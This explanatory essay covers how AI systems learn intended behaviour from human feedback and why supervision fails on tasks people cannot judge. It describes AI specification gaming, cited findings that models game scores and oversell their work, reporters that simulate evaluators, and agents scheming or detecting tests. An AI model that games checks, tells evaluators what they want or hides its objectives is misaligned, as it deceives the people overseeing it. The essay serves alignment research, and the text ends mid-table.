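# Specifying Intended Behaviour When People Cannot Judge Each Case

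## How AI systems learn a task from examples

Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, a process in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. Programmers write the training procedure, but they don't write rules for summarising a report or answering a medical question, because nobody knows how to spell out such skills. Instead, people show the system good answers or mark which of its answers are better. A system's *specification* is the examples, scores or rules that people use to indicate the behaviour they want. Its *intended behaviour* is what the people training it meant it to do. The two can differ, and the risk is greatest on tasks where people cannot tell good work from bad. This problem follows directly from the way training works, and AI safety researchers described it as a distinct problem in 2018.

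### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

A demonstration is an example of a person doing a task, and training on it makes the system more likely to do the task the same way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through this stage early. Such a model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, so it continues a text instead of responding to it. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The raw model may continue with a similar question about Germany. After training on written questions and answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

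In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs, so they only have to recognise good work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues based their method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs. The contractors who did most of the judging took three to five seconds over a typical pair. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand, which produced a clumsier backflip.

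A score is a number given to a single output, either by a person, say on a scale from 1 to 7, or by a program. Lambert's simplest case is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Programs can also score answers to mathematics problems by checking them, and training against such checks takes up a growing share of the computing that goes into language models. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

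The *evaluator* is the person, group or program whose verdicts serve as the training signal. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed, the evaluators were about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends) and rankings of the model's replies for another 33,000. Contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which produced a lot of data because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

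### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can sit beside a system and judge every attempt it makes during training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the *reward model*, to the verdicts they have. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r, which is higher for outputs that the evaluators would tend to prefer. The usual link between the numbers and the verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

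P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that evaluators will choose A in about 73 out of 100 comparisons. Equal rewards give 50 out of 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the result of a game.

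Fitting the reward model means lowering its *training loss*, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions match the examples. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's verdict. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. Training changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers, a little at a time to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Learning from demonstrations also lowers a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words the person wrote.

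If evaluators choose A over B in 75 cases out of 100, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1. That figure depends only on the count, so it is the same whether evaluators chose A because it was more accurate, longer or more flattering. The learner receives inputs and verdicts, with no record of what the evaluators were looking for or what the developer hoped they would look for.

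InstructGPT's contractors were also not the users who had written the prompts. They had to work out from the text alone what a user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their reading could differ from what the user meant. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Scattered disagreement of this kind is manageable. The 2017 experiments assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, and the method still worked. This allowance covers slips of attention, but it does not correct mistakes that evaluators make consistently.

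Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the *policy*, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply. The policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable, a process called reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it.

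In practice the policy does not chase reward alone. Developers usually maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, called the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's new probabilities and its old ones. If training has made some reply ten times as likely as it was at the start, that reply costs β × 2.3. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. The penalty is there because the reward model is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy with enough freedom will arrive at outputs that score well and are bad.

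The whole procedure works well for ordinary requests. The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Behaviour on cases outside the training data

A low training loss means that a model fits its examples. Users care about *generalisation*, which is how a trained system behaves on cases outside those examples. Ouyang and colleagues tested one form of it by dividing their contractors into five groups, training reward models on the verdicts of four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the verdicts of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, a small drop. The finished policy could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although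 both were very rare in its training data. However, the examples alone do not determine how a system will generalise, and the developers learned of these successes by testing for them.

Problems are more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it encounters later. Machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs that resemble their training data. Reinforcement learning itself causes a shift, because as the policy improves, it produces behaviour unlike anything the evaluators saw at the start. In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model using only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, this reward model sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, so the rallies went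 on without end. Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting new comparisons throughout training.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces a starker result from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new player from scratch using its rewards. The rewards kept rising while the player's actual game score collapsed. The researchers could see this because Atari games keep a true score, but a person asking a chatbot for advice has no such score to check the advice against.

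### Errors that people notice as soon as they look

Failures of this sort are a type of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (*Specification gaming*, 2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it based on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult, and the arm instead earned the reward by flipping the block upside down, which raised its bottom face.

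The designers' formula was wrong, but they could reliably check it by watching the arm. Anyone who watches for a few seconds can see that it has stacked nothing. A fix is also easy to think of. The score should require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

In the 2017 work on comparisons, people trained a robot hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In this case, the evaluators' own judgments were wrong. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let people judge depth, but someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding the object.

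More capable systems still game their scores. Krakovna and colleagues predicted this, reasoning that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) summarises tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models gamed their scores in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, so a system can evidently understand the intention fairly well and still act on the score.

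### The difficulty as researchers stated it in 2018

All of these repairs rely on a person who can recognise the failure. Between May and November 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind published three papers on what happens when nobody can recognise it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much they demand of the human. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others but can still judge the results. For example, a person would struggle to work the robot's joints directly but can recognise a backflip on sight. The paper compares these two kinds of task to problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. In even harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether a given answer is right, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw is too subtle to detect.

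Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, made the same point by asking where a training signal could come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is being driven well. They saw no clear way to get a meaningful signal for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge, and waiting several years to see how the economy grows would be far too slow for training. Developers then tend to fall back on a short-term measure that usually correlates with the goal, but hard optimisation can break that correlation. The paper's example is user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained to maximise satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving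 high ratings.

The DeepMind paper by Leike and colleagues is the most explicit about the assumption behind reward modelling, which is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. That seems true of backflips and probably of most everyday writing. But they note that direct evaluation can be difficult. Machine code is extremely technical, a corporate network or a folded protein is highly complex, and a new gene in an ecosystem has effects that appear long after people have judged the result. They conclude that unaided people cannot solve such tasks with reward modelling. A flipped Lego block is easy to spot, but people may approve machine code with a subtle error just as they would correct code, and the reward model will then learn to score it highly too.

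Each of the three papers proposed helping the evaluator with other AI systems, through debate, splitting questions into smaller ones, or trained assistants. The same difficulty now also affects the research meant to solve it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that would do alignment research, the study of how to make AI behave as people intend. It finds direct training on human feedback insufficient for much of this research, because human approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

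## Intended behaviour, and tasks that people cannot judge

A reviewer who approves code with a subtle error has approved something they did not want, so "what they wanted" cannot simply mean "what they approved". When nobody can see the error, the obvious definitions of the intended answer give different results.

### Three meanings of "the intended answer"

Suppose an evaluator asks a system a question. The intended answer could be the *actual verdict*, which is the answer the evaluator marks as correct. It could be the *informed verdict*, which is the answer they would give with more time and information. Or it could be the answer that matches the *fact* they asked about. If the question is about the capital of France, all three are Paris. The three can differ when the question is about a hidden bug, a medical forecast or taste in poems.

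Suppose a payroll program works on every date except 29 February, when it pays nobody. A reviewer reads it, misses the fault and marks "no bugs" as correct. If the reviewer's actual verdict defines the intended answer, a system that reports the fault is wrong and the reviewer can't be mistaken. This is strange, because the reviewer was asking about the program, not about their own opinion of it. The informed verdict would be correct here, because the reviewer would find the fault with another day and a list of test dates.

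Even whether a program has a bug can depend on an earlier decision, because a bug is a departure from what the program should do. If the company has never settled how to pay people on unpaid leave who work one day, checking can show how the program treats them, but it can't show whether that treatment is a bug. The company has to decide how they should be paid first.

Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient's cancer is to return within five years, and has a hunch of 10%. A system judged by the doctor's actual verdict does best by repeating the hunch. The informed verdict depends on how much information the doctor gets. The patient's full file might move the doctor to 20%, and a genetic test to 60%. Waiting five years would show whether the cancer returned. Each of these is what the doctor would conclude with more information, and the definition doesn't specify how much information to include.

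Whether the cancer returns has a single answer, but no system can know it today, so people can ask only for the system's best estimate from the evidence it has. An estimate of 20% isn't wrong merely because this patient relapses. Estimates of 20% are *calibrated* if about 20 of every 100 patients who receive them relapse, and checking that takes many patients and five years.

Extra time doesn't always bring people closer to the truth, either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave non-experts long answers written by a GPT-4 model. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and they could look things up online. After doing so, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. So for an informed verdict to be reliably correct, people must reason better as well as read more, and someone has to specify what counts as better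 reasoning.

The informed verdict is least useful as a standard for poems. If a reader asks which of two poems they enjoy more, their actual verdict settles it. But a year of reading sonnets might lead them to prefer one poem, and a year of reading free verse the other, without their making a mistake in either case. Learning who wrote a poem could also change their verdict. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) recounts earlier research in which readers identified AI-generated poetry with only 46.6% accuracy and rated it above human poetry for rhythm and beauty. A reader who learned that a machine had written their favourite might rate it lower. Whether that would be a correction or a prejudice depends on whether authorship should count, which is itself a matter of taste.

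For questions of fact, the most workable definition of the intended answer is the system's best estimate of the fact, and for personal taste it is the actual verdict. The informed verdict is still useful as evidence, since people usually discover that they were wrong by taking a second, longer look. Developers can't train on a fact that nobody knows, so they should keep the definition of the intended answer separate from the signal that stands in for it during training.

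### Hard to do, hard to check and hard to supervise

A task can be difficult to do or difficult to check, and the two are largely independent. The simulated robot's backflip was hard to do but easy to check. Adding up a restaurant bill is easy both to do and to check. Setting a country's interest rates is hard in both ways. Other tasks are easy to do but hard to check. A witness can easily say who walked down an empty street this morning, but a listener who wasn't there has nothing to compare the report with. Reward modelling relies on the reverse being true, that checking a task is easier than doing it. An AI system that has read or seen more than its evaluator is often in the same position as the witness.

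A separate question is whether a task has a clear standard of success. A *crisp* task has clear criteria, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on it. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. Leike described this distinction in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" (*Musings on the Alignment Problem*, November 2024), and *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, also uses it.

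Some fuzzy tasks are nonetheless easy to judge. Few people could write down exactly what makes something a bus, but they recognise one in a photograph almost without fail. A *hard-to-supervise* task is one on which the evaluator's verdicts on single cases are systematically wrong. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of task:

| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | Whether a proof is valid, when a program checks each line | Whether a long program has a security hole, when a person judges by reading it |
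| **Fuzzy** | Whether a photograph shows a bus | Whether an experiment shows that an AI system is safe |

How hard a task is to supervise depends on the evaluator as well as the task. Someone with a good testing tool might find the program with the security hole easy to supervise. The word "systematically" matters because extra reviewers add little if they all overlook the same kind of hole.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an online essay on testing AI systems, uses "fuzzy" differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because a clear goal is hard to check. This definition suits the essay's purpose of explaining why fuzzy tasks rarely make it into benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). For training, it helps to distinguish the two causes, because when the goal is unclear someone has to decide what it should be, and when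 a clear goal is hard to check people need better evidence of whether it was met.

A question can be less crisp than it sounds. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked whether claims in AI news reporting were factual reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Sometimes there is too much to read. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied people checking AI-written research reports, which draw together many scientific sources. They found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable claims and that a hard claim can take hours to check. Their annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. In principle, more time and staff would fix this.

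Missing expertise is harder to fix by adding staff. In a trial run, Huang and colleagues asked specialists in one branch of language-model research to check reports on a neighbouring branch, and the work became slower and less accurate. A second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, so agreement rose but the answers didn't improve. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may be able to rule out a diagnosis in her own field without knowing the right one. The paper shows how to combine such partial verdicts into an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy, though each verdict provides much less information than a correct answer would.

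Outcomes can also arrive too late for training, as with economic policy. The five-year cancer forecast is easy to check, but only after five years. Developers can use old cases with recorded outcomes, but treatments change, and the old patients may differ from new ones.

In other cases there is no agreed standard. Teachers may disagree about what makes a good lesson even when they have watched the same video and have all the time they need. The lack of an agreed standard makes a task fuzzy, while the other causes can also affect crisp tasks. If the only standard is the evaluator's own liking, as with a reader's favourite poem, the evaluator can't be systematically wrong and the task is not hard to supervise. Tasks are difficult to supervise when people disagree about how to judge them but a judgement can still be wrong.

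Finally, the deciding fact may be hidden from everyone who could act as an evaluator. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats this as a limit of the evaluator. Evaluators can only establish differences that they can perceive, so two answers that look alike to them receive the same verdict, however different they are. Asking the system harder questions doesn't change this limit, because a capable system can produce whatever the evaluator expects to see. A group can distinguish more than any one member if some members notice differences the others miss, but enlarging the group doesn't help when the fact is hidden from all of them.

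### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2017 comparison experiments, asked which parts of a model's knowledge people can get at. A model might be trained to predict what a woman named Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. Nobody can compare a statement about her thoughts with the thoughts themselves, so this training gives the model no incentive to report them, and it may have no means of putting what it has learned about them into words.

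Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or reach it by *transfer*. Information is reached by transfer if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also give it correctly. For example, a model that learns to forecast the next hour and the next day might also forecast the next month. Information that people cannot reach by applying these two rules repeatedly is *inaccessible*. In practice the boundary is gradual, since some checks are possible but take a lot of work.

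Many ordinary questions have an accessible version and an inaccessible one. People can check what their bank statement shows more easily than how much money they could really spend. They can see what is on their computer's screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer. An evaluator can tell whether an argument convinces them but may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

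Transfer is the weaker of the two routes. If nobody can check a model's forecast for next year, nobody can tell whether the model's skill has carried over. The information may then count as accessible even though no one has good reason to trust it. Christiano considered this kind of transfer uncertain and thought it unlikely that a model of Alice's speech would start describing her thoughts unprompted.

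When information is inaccessible, such as what Alice is thinking, an evaluator can avoid a false verdict by declining to give one. The harm begins when the evaluator instead judges by how plausible an account sounds, because a true account and a convincing false one may then earn the same reward.

In some cases, the asker may not even have the concepts needed to understand the right answer. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explanatory essay on Christiano's idea, describes a hypothetical system that works out that Alice is ill because of exotic nanobots. If the people asking have no notion of such things, the system may answer "Alice is sick", as a person with the same observations would. This is a problem for the view that the intended answer is the fact people asked about, because that view assumes that the concepts in the question can express the fact. According to the essay,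 Christiano responds that people may not need the full explanation if they can still see the consequences. For example, a system could protect people from the nanobots' effects on their health without teaching them how the nanobots work. This helps only if people can see the important consequences in time.

### How accurately people judge AI work

To measure how well people judge work at the edge of their ability, researchers need to know the right answers when the evaluators don't. Huang and colleagues did this by planting errors. They recruited PhD students in five areas, including control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on as first author. AI systems wrote reports answering the questions, and each student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers then selected about 40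 important or risky claims from each report.

About a quarter of the items the students saw were hidden tests. Of the 143 test claims, 120 were sentences the researchers had made false, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The students could search the literature. They knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

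Without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 84%, because 120 of the claims were false and only 23 were true. The students made 56 mistakes, so they must have accepted at least 33 false claims, even if they rejected every true one. In training, each of those approvals would reward the system for a false claim.

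The researchers chose difficult claims and wrote most of the errors themselves, so the score doesn't estimate how often experts err on an ordinary report. Of the test-set claims they had not altered, 27% were unsupported, a much smaller share than among the hidden tests. Bad test questions can't explain the result, though. When the researchers later showed the students how they had made the test claims, the students agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

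The students' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of examining verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers. This large gain suggests that people are better at weighing two arguments than at finding every flaw alone. But when a student and the AI both started out wrong, the student's revised answer was still wrong in every case.

Studies of other tasks give a similar impression. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, a fuzzy task. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but 29% of those that were two points off. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer. Human annotators had marked all 30 as successful, but the paper counted 8 as failures.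 It used its own guidelines, so some of that gap may reflect a stricter standard.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 members of the public on nine sets of questions. Excluding one set that was too easy for the AI, individuals were right 43.5% of the time, majority votes 49.9% and GPT-5-mini, a fairly small AI model, 68.9%. Most of these questions asked people to find an answer rather than to judge an AI's work, so the figures mainly show how far behind the AI an unaided evaluator may start. One set did test oversight, by asking people to detect sabotage by AI agents. On that set, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and majority votes 42.2%. Voting helped on most of the other sets, as it should when people make different mistakes. Its failure to help here could mean that people made the same mistakes, but the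 set had only 64 items, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Judging whether an AI system is safe

All of these studies had some kind of answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about tasks that have no answer key and are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Its main example is the *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not *scheming*. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

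Suppose developers give a new agent 1,000 honesty tests and it passes 990. A reviewer can easily confirm that the tests ran and that the passes were counted correctly. It is harder to judge what the result implies about how the agent will behave when it is later running a company's computers. The developers can't safely find out by putting it in a position to do serious damage, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately implanted flaws, and measurements of the agent's internal workings. They then have to decide how much they can infer from each result about the agent's real conduct, and how to combine results that may all depend on the same assumption.

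Small details can change what the evidence shows. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI researcher that saves a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py. If the agent under test can see that name, it can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. The 990 passes would then show only how the agent behaves when it knows about the test.

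Nearly every source of difficulty is present here. The agent's objective is hidden, the evidence may run to more papers than anyone can read, experts disagree about how to weigh it, and the outcome is known only after release. The question still has a factual answer, because the agent either is scheming or is not. But even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the estimate was sound. A year without incident is compatible with both a 2% risk and a 20% risk, and developers can't release the same agent a hundred times to find out which was right.

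One might object that AI systems already do well on fuzzy tasks such as writing, so training on a broad range of checkable tasks may be enough. The paper replies that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because readers can judge it reliably. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people misjudge. The reply seems sound, although it doesn't rule out that some skills will carry over. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some informal support. It reports that AI systems often oversell their work or play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on those that a program can't easily check.

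The evidence for systematic error in safety research is mostly indirect. It comes from past mistakes in science and known faults of current models, and nobody has measured how often safety assessments are wrong. The paper also predicts that the errors will become harder to spot, because training on human approval favours mistakes that people miss.

### The reply that science corrects itself

Scientists have always worked on questions they couldn't judge well, and they have still made progress. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. On this view, no individual verdict has to be reliable, because people who build on a mistaken idea find that it fails and revise it.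 The UK researchers accept this as a description of much of science, and it also applies to many AI tasks. The payroll bug will become apparent on the next 29 February, and a hospital can compare its forecasts with what happened to its patients.

How well people can correct one another's mistakes depends on how easily they can test claims against evidence. Physicists can usually test their hypotheses fairly directly. In psychology, where it is harder to confirm a hypothesis with much confidence, errors have lasted longer. Checking also works better when the people involved make different mistakes, and a research field that relied on many copies of one AI model would lose some of that variety.

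How quickly mistakes are corrected also matters. Einstein's paper came eighteen years after Michelson and Morley's experiment. A scientific field can wait that long and still end up with the right theory, but a training process uses today's verdicts to shape a system that people will start using within months. Correcting those verdicts later improves the next system but doesn't undo what the current one did in the meantime.

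The reply fails altogether when the mistake people would learn from is too harmful to risk. Car makers can crash a car with dummies inside before they sell it, but with a sufficiently capable AI system, release may be the first real test of whether a safety assessment was right. If the assessment was too optimistic, the system could do catastrophic damage before anyone corrects the error. How much this matters depends on how capable and independent the system is. Trial and error remains reasonable for a system that could do little harm.

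Developers can learn from some mistakes before that point. The paper notes that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their deception is obvious. Developers can correct such faults while the stakes are low, but they can't be sure that the corrections will hold in more capable systems. To test supervision methods, the paper suggests tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The non-experts try a method, and the experts' answers show whether it worked. Another option is to use research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends. Both approaches require someone to know the answer already, so neither can directly test a method on a question that no human can yet judge.

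## Why correct examples do not settle what is learned

A set of correct answers fits more than one rule, and some of those rules give wrong answers in the cases that people cannot check. Developers could respond to unreliable verdicts by leaving out every case that people find hard to judge, in the hope that a system trained on the rest would also answer the hard cases correctly. This can fail even if every remaining label is correct, because the system may learn one of the faulty rules.

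### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop even sophisticated thieves if operated correctly. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI system to do it.

The system's core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch a predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgements. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

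A video that shows a diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating whether or not the diamond is really there. The search may therefore settle on a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Training reinforces plans that help the thief do this, because the photograph earns the same rating as a safe diamond.

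The owner could install more cameras. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the cameras. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

The developers would rather ask the system what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must take the tampering into account. This is *latent knowledge*, meaning information a model has computed about something its evaluator cannot observe. To extract it, the developers attach a second output, the *reporter*, to the predictor's internal computation. They train the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

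People can't label the hard cases, so the developers use easy ones. They let a weak AI system run the vault. People can fully understand its plans, and its attempts at tampering are obvious, so every answer in the training set is correct. The developers hope that the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two policies with the same score

One reporter that would pass this training follows the *honest policy*, which is to report the system's own best guess about the question asked. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the reporter would find the points the diamond occupies, check whether they lie on the pedestal, and answer yes or no.

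Another reporter that would pass is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer that the evaluator would mark as correct. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator because the evaluator here is a person. It works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. It does not use anything else the predictor has computed about the diamond.

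In the training cases, people can always tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. Their training loss is also the same, because it depends only on the answers and the labels. Their answers differ when a plan replaces the diamond with a fake that nobody could detect on camera. The honest reporter then says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe. If the owner relies on the human simulator, the search can still find plans that get a high rating by fooling the camera.

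In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano describes a broader category, the *instrumental policy*, which is to give whatever answers will get a low training loss. A system following this policy answers well only while good answers lower the loss. When the loss measures agreement with people, the policy amounts to the human simulator. If developers switched to a different loss, the system would exploit the weaknesses of the new one. Such a system need not be scheming, because it may have no further objective that a low loss would serve.

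### Goodman's "grue"

The same puzzle arises for any attempt to learn from examples. Philosophers know it from Nelson Goodman, who published his version in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make contradictory predictions about any emerald first examined after t.

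Goodman argued that mentioning a time in its definition does not make "grue" more artificial than "green". He defined a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", so neither language is more basic on purely formal grounds. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This explains how people choose but does not independently prove that they choose correctly.

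In the vault, "a person would conclude that the diamond is there" agrees with "the diamond is there" in every case the developers use, just as "grue" agrees with "green" before t. But nobody is tempted to believe that emeralds are grue, whereas a system could naturally learn to predict what people will say. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar contrast. A system trained not to kill people could in theory have learned to spare them except on one particular date, but such a rule is needlessly complicated, and in practice nobody expects it. The human simulator follows a single short rule with no such arbitrary exception.

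More varied examples rule out some mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which developers want a chatbot to stop repeating superstitions, so they reward it for denying that a broken mirror brings bad luck. The chatbot might learn to deny everything, including that a fork in an electrical socket will give you a shock. Adding the fork example to the training data fixes that. The chatbot might then learn to give whatever answer would be most popular on a question-and-answer website, which another example could rule out. But no correctly labelled example that the evaluator can judge will rule out the evaluation simulator, because it always gives the evaluator's answer.

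### The argument in steps

The argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a system for agreeing with the evaluator's verdicts.
2. The evaluator is right about every training case, so the honest policy and the evaluation simulator both agree with every verdict.
3. The evaluator is wrong about some other cases, and there the two policies give different answers.
4. Training does not discriminate between policies that are equally successful on the training cases.
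5. Training may therefore produce either policy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem. It describes the training situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions the system makes, and one is the reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the system has that variable's value when it decides. The paper represents a distribution shift as a change in the probabilities of some variables.

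### Honesty and truthfulness

The theorem relies on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the system's best guess. For a question about some variable Y, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes) for every other possible answer y′

where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. If that model gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, the honest answer is that the sun is shining. This is a coarser standard than asking for the probabilities themselves.

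Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen, who are 99% accurate, to tell him whether a player is offside. When they make a mistake and the referee follows them, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a valid goal. His call is also honest but wrong, though this time the error comes from his beliefs about the world, since he had the information he needed.

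Developers usually can't observe what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can reward correct answers when they know them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information to determine the answer, because its best guesses are always correct. This supports training with correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a system trained this way will stay honest on other cases.

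### The theorem applied to checking code

Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. The diagram has four main variables. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the system's answer, E is a human engineer's verdict, and U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. During training, the engineer can see whether the code is correct, so E always equals Y. Later the system receives code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect, so E is only the engineer's best guess.

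| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest policy | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
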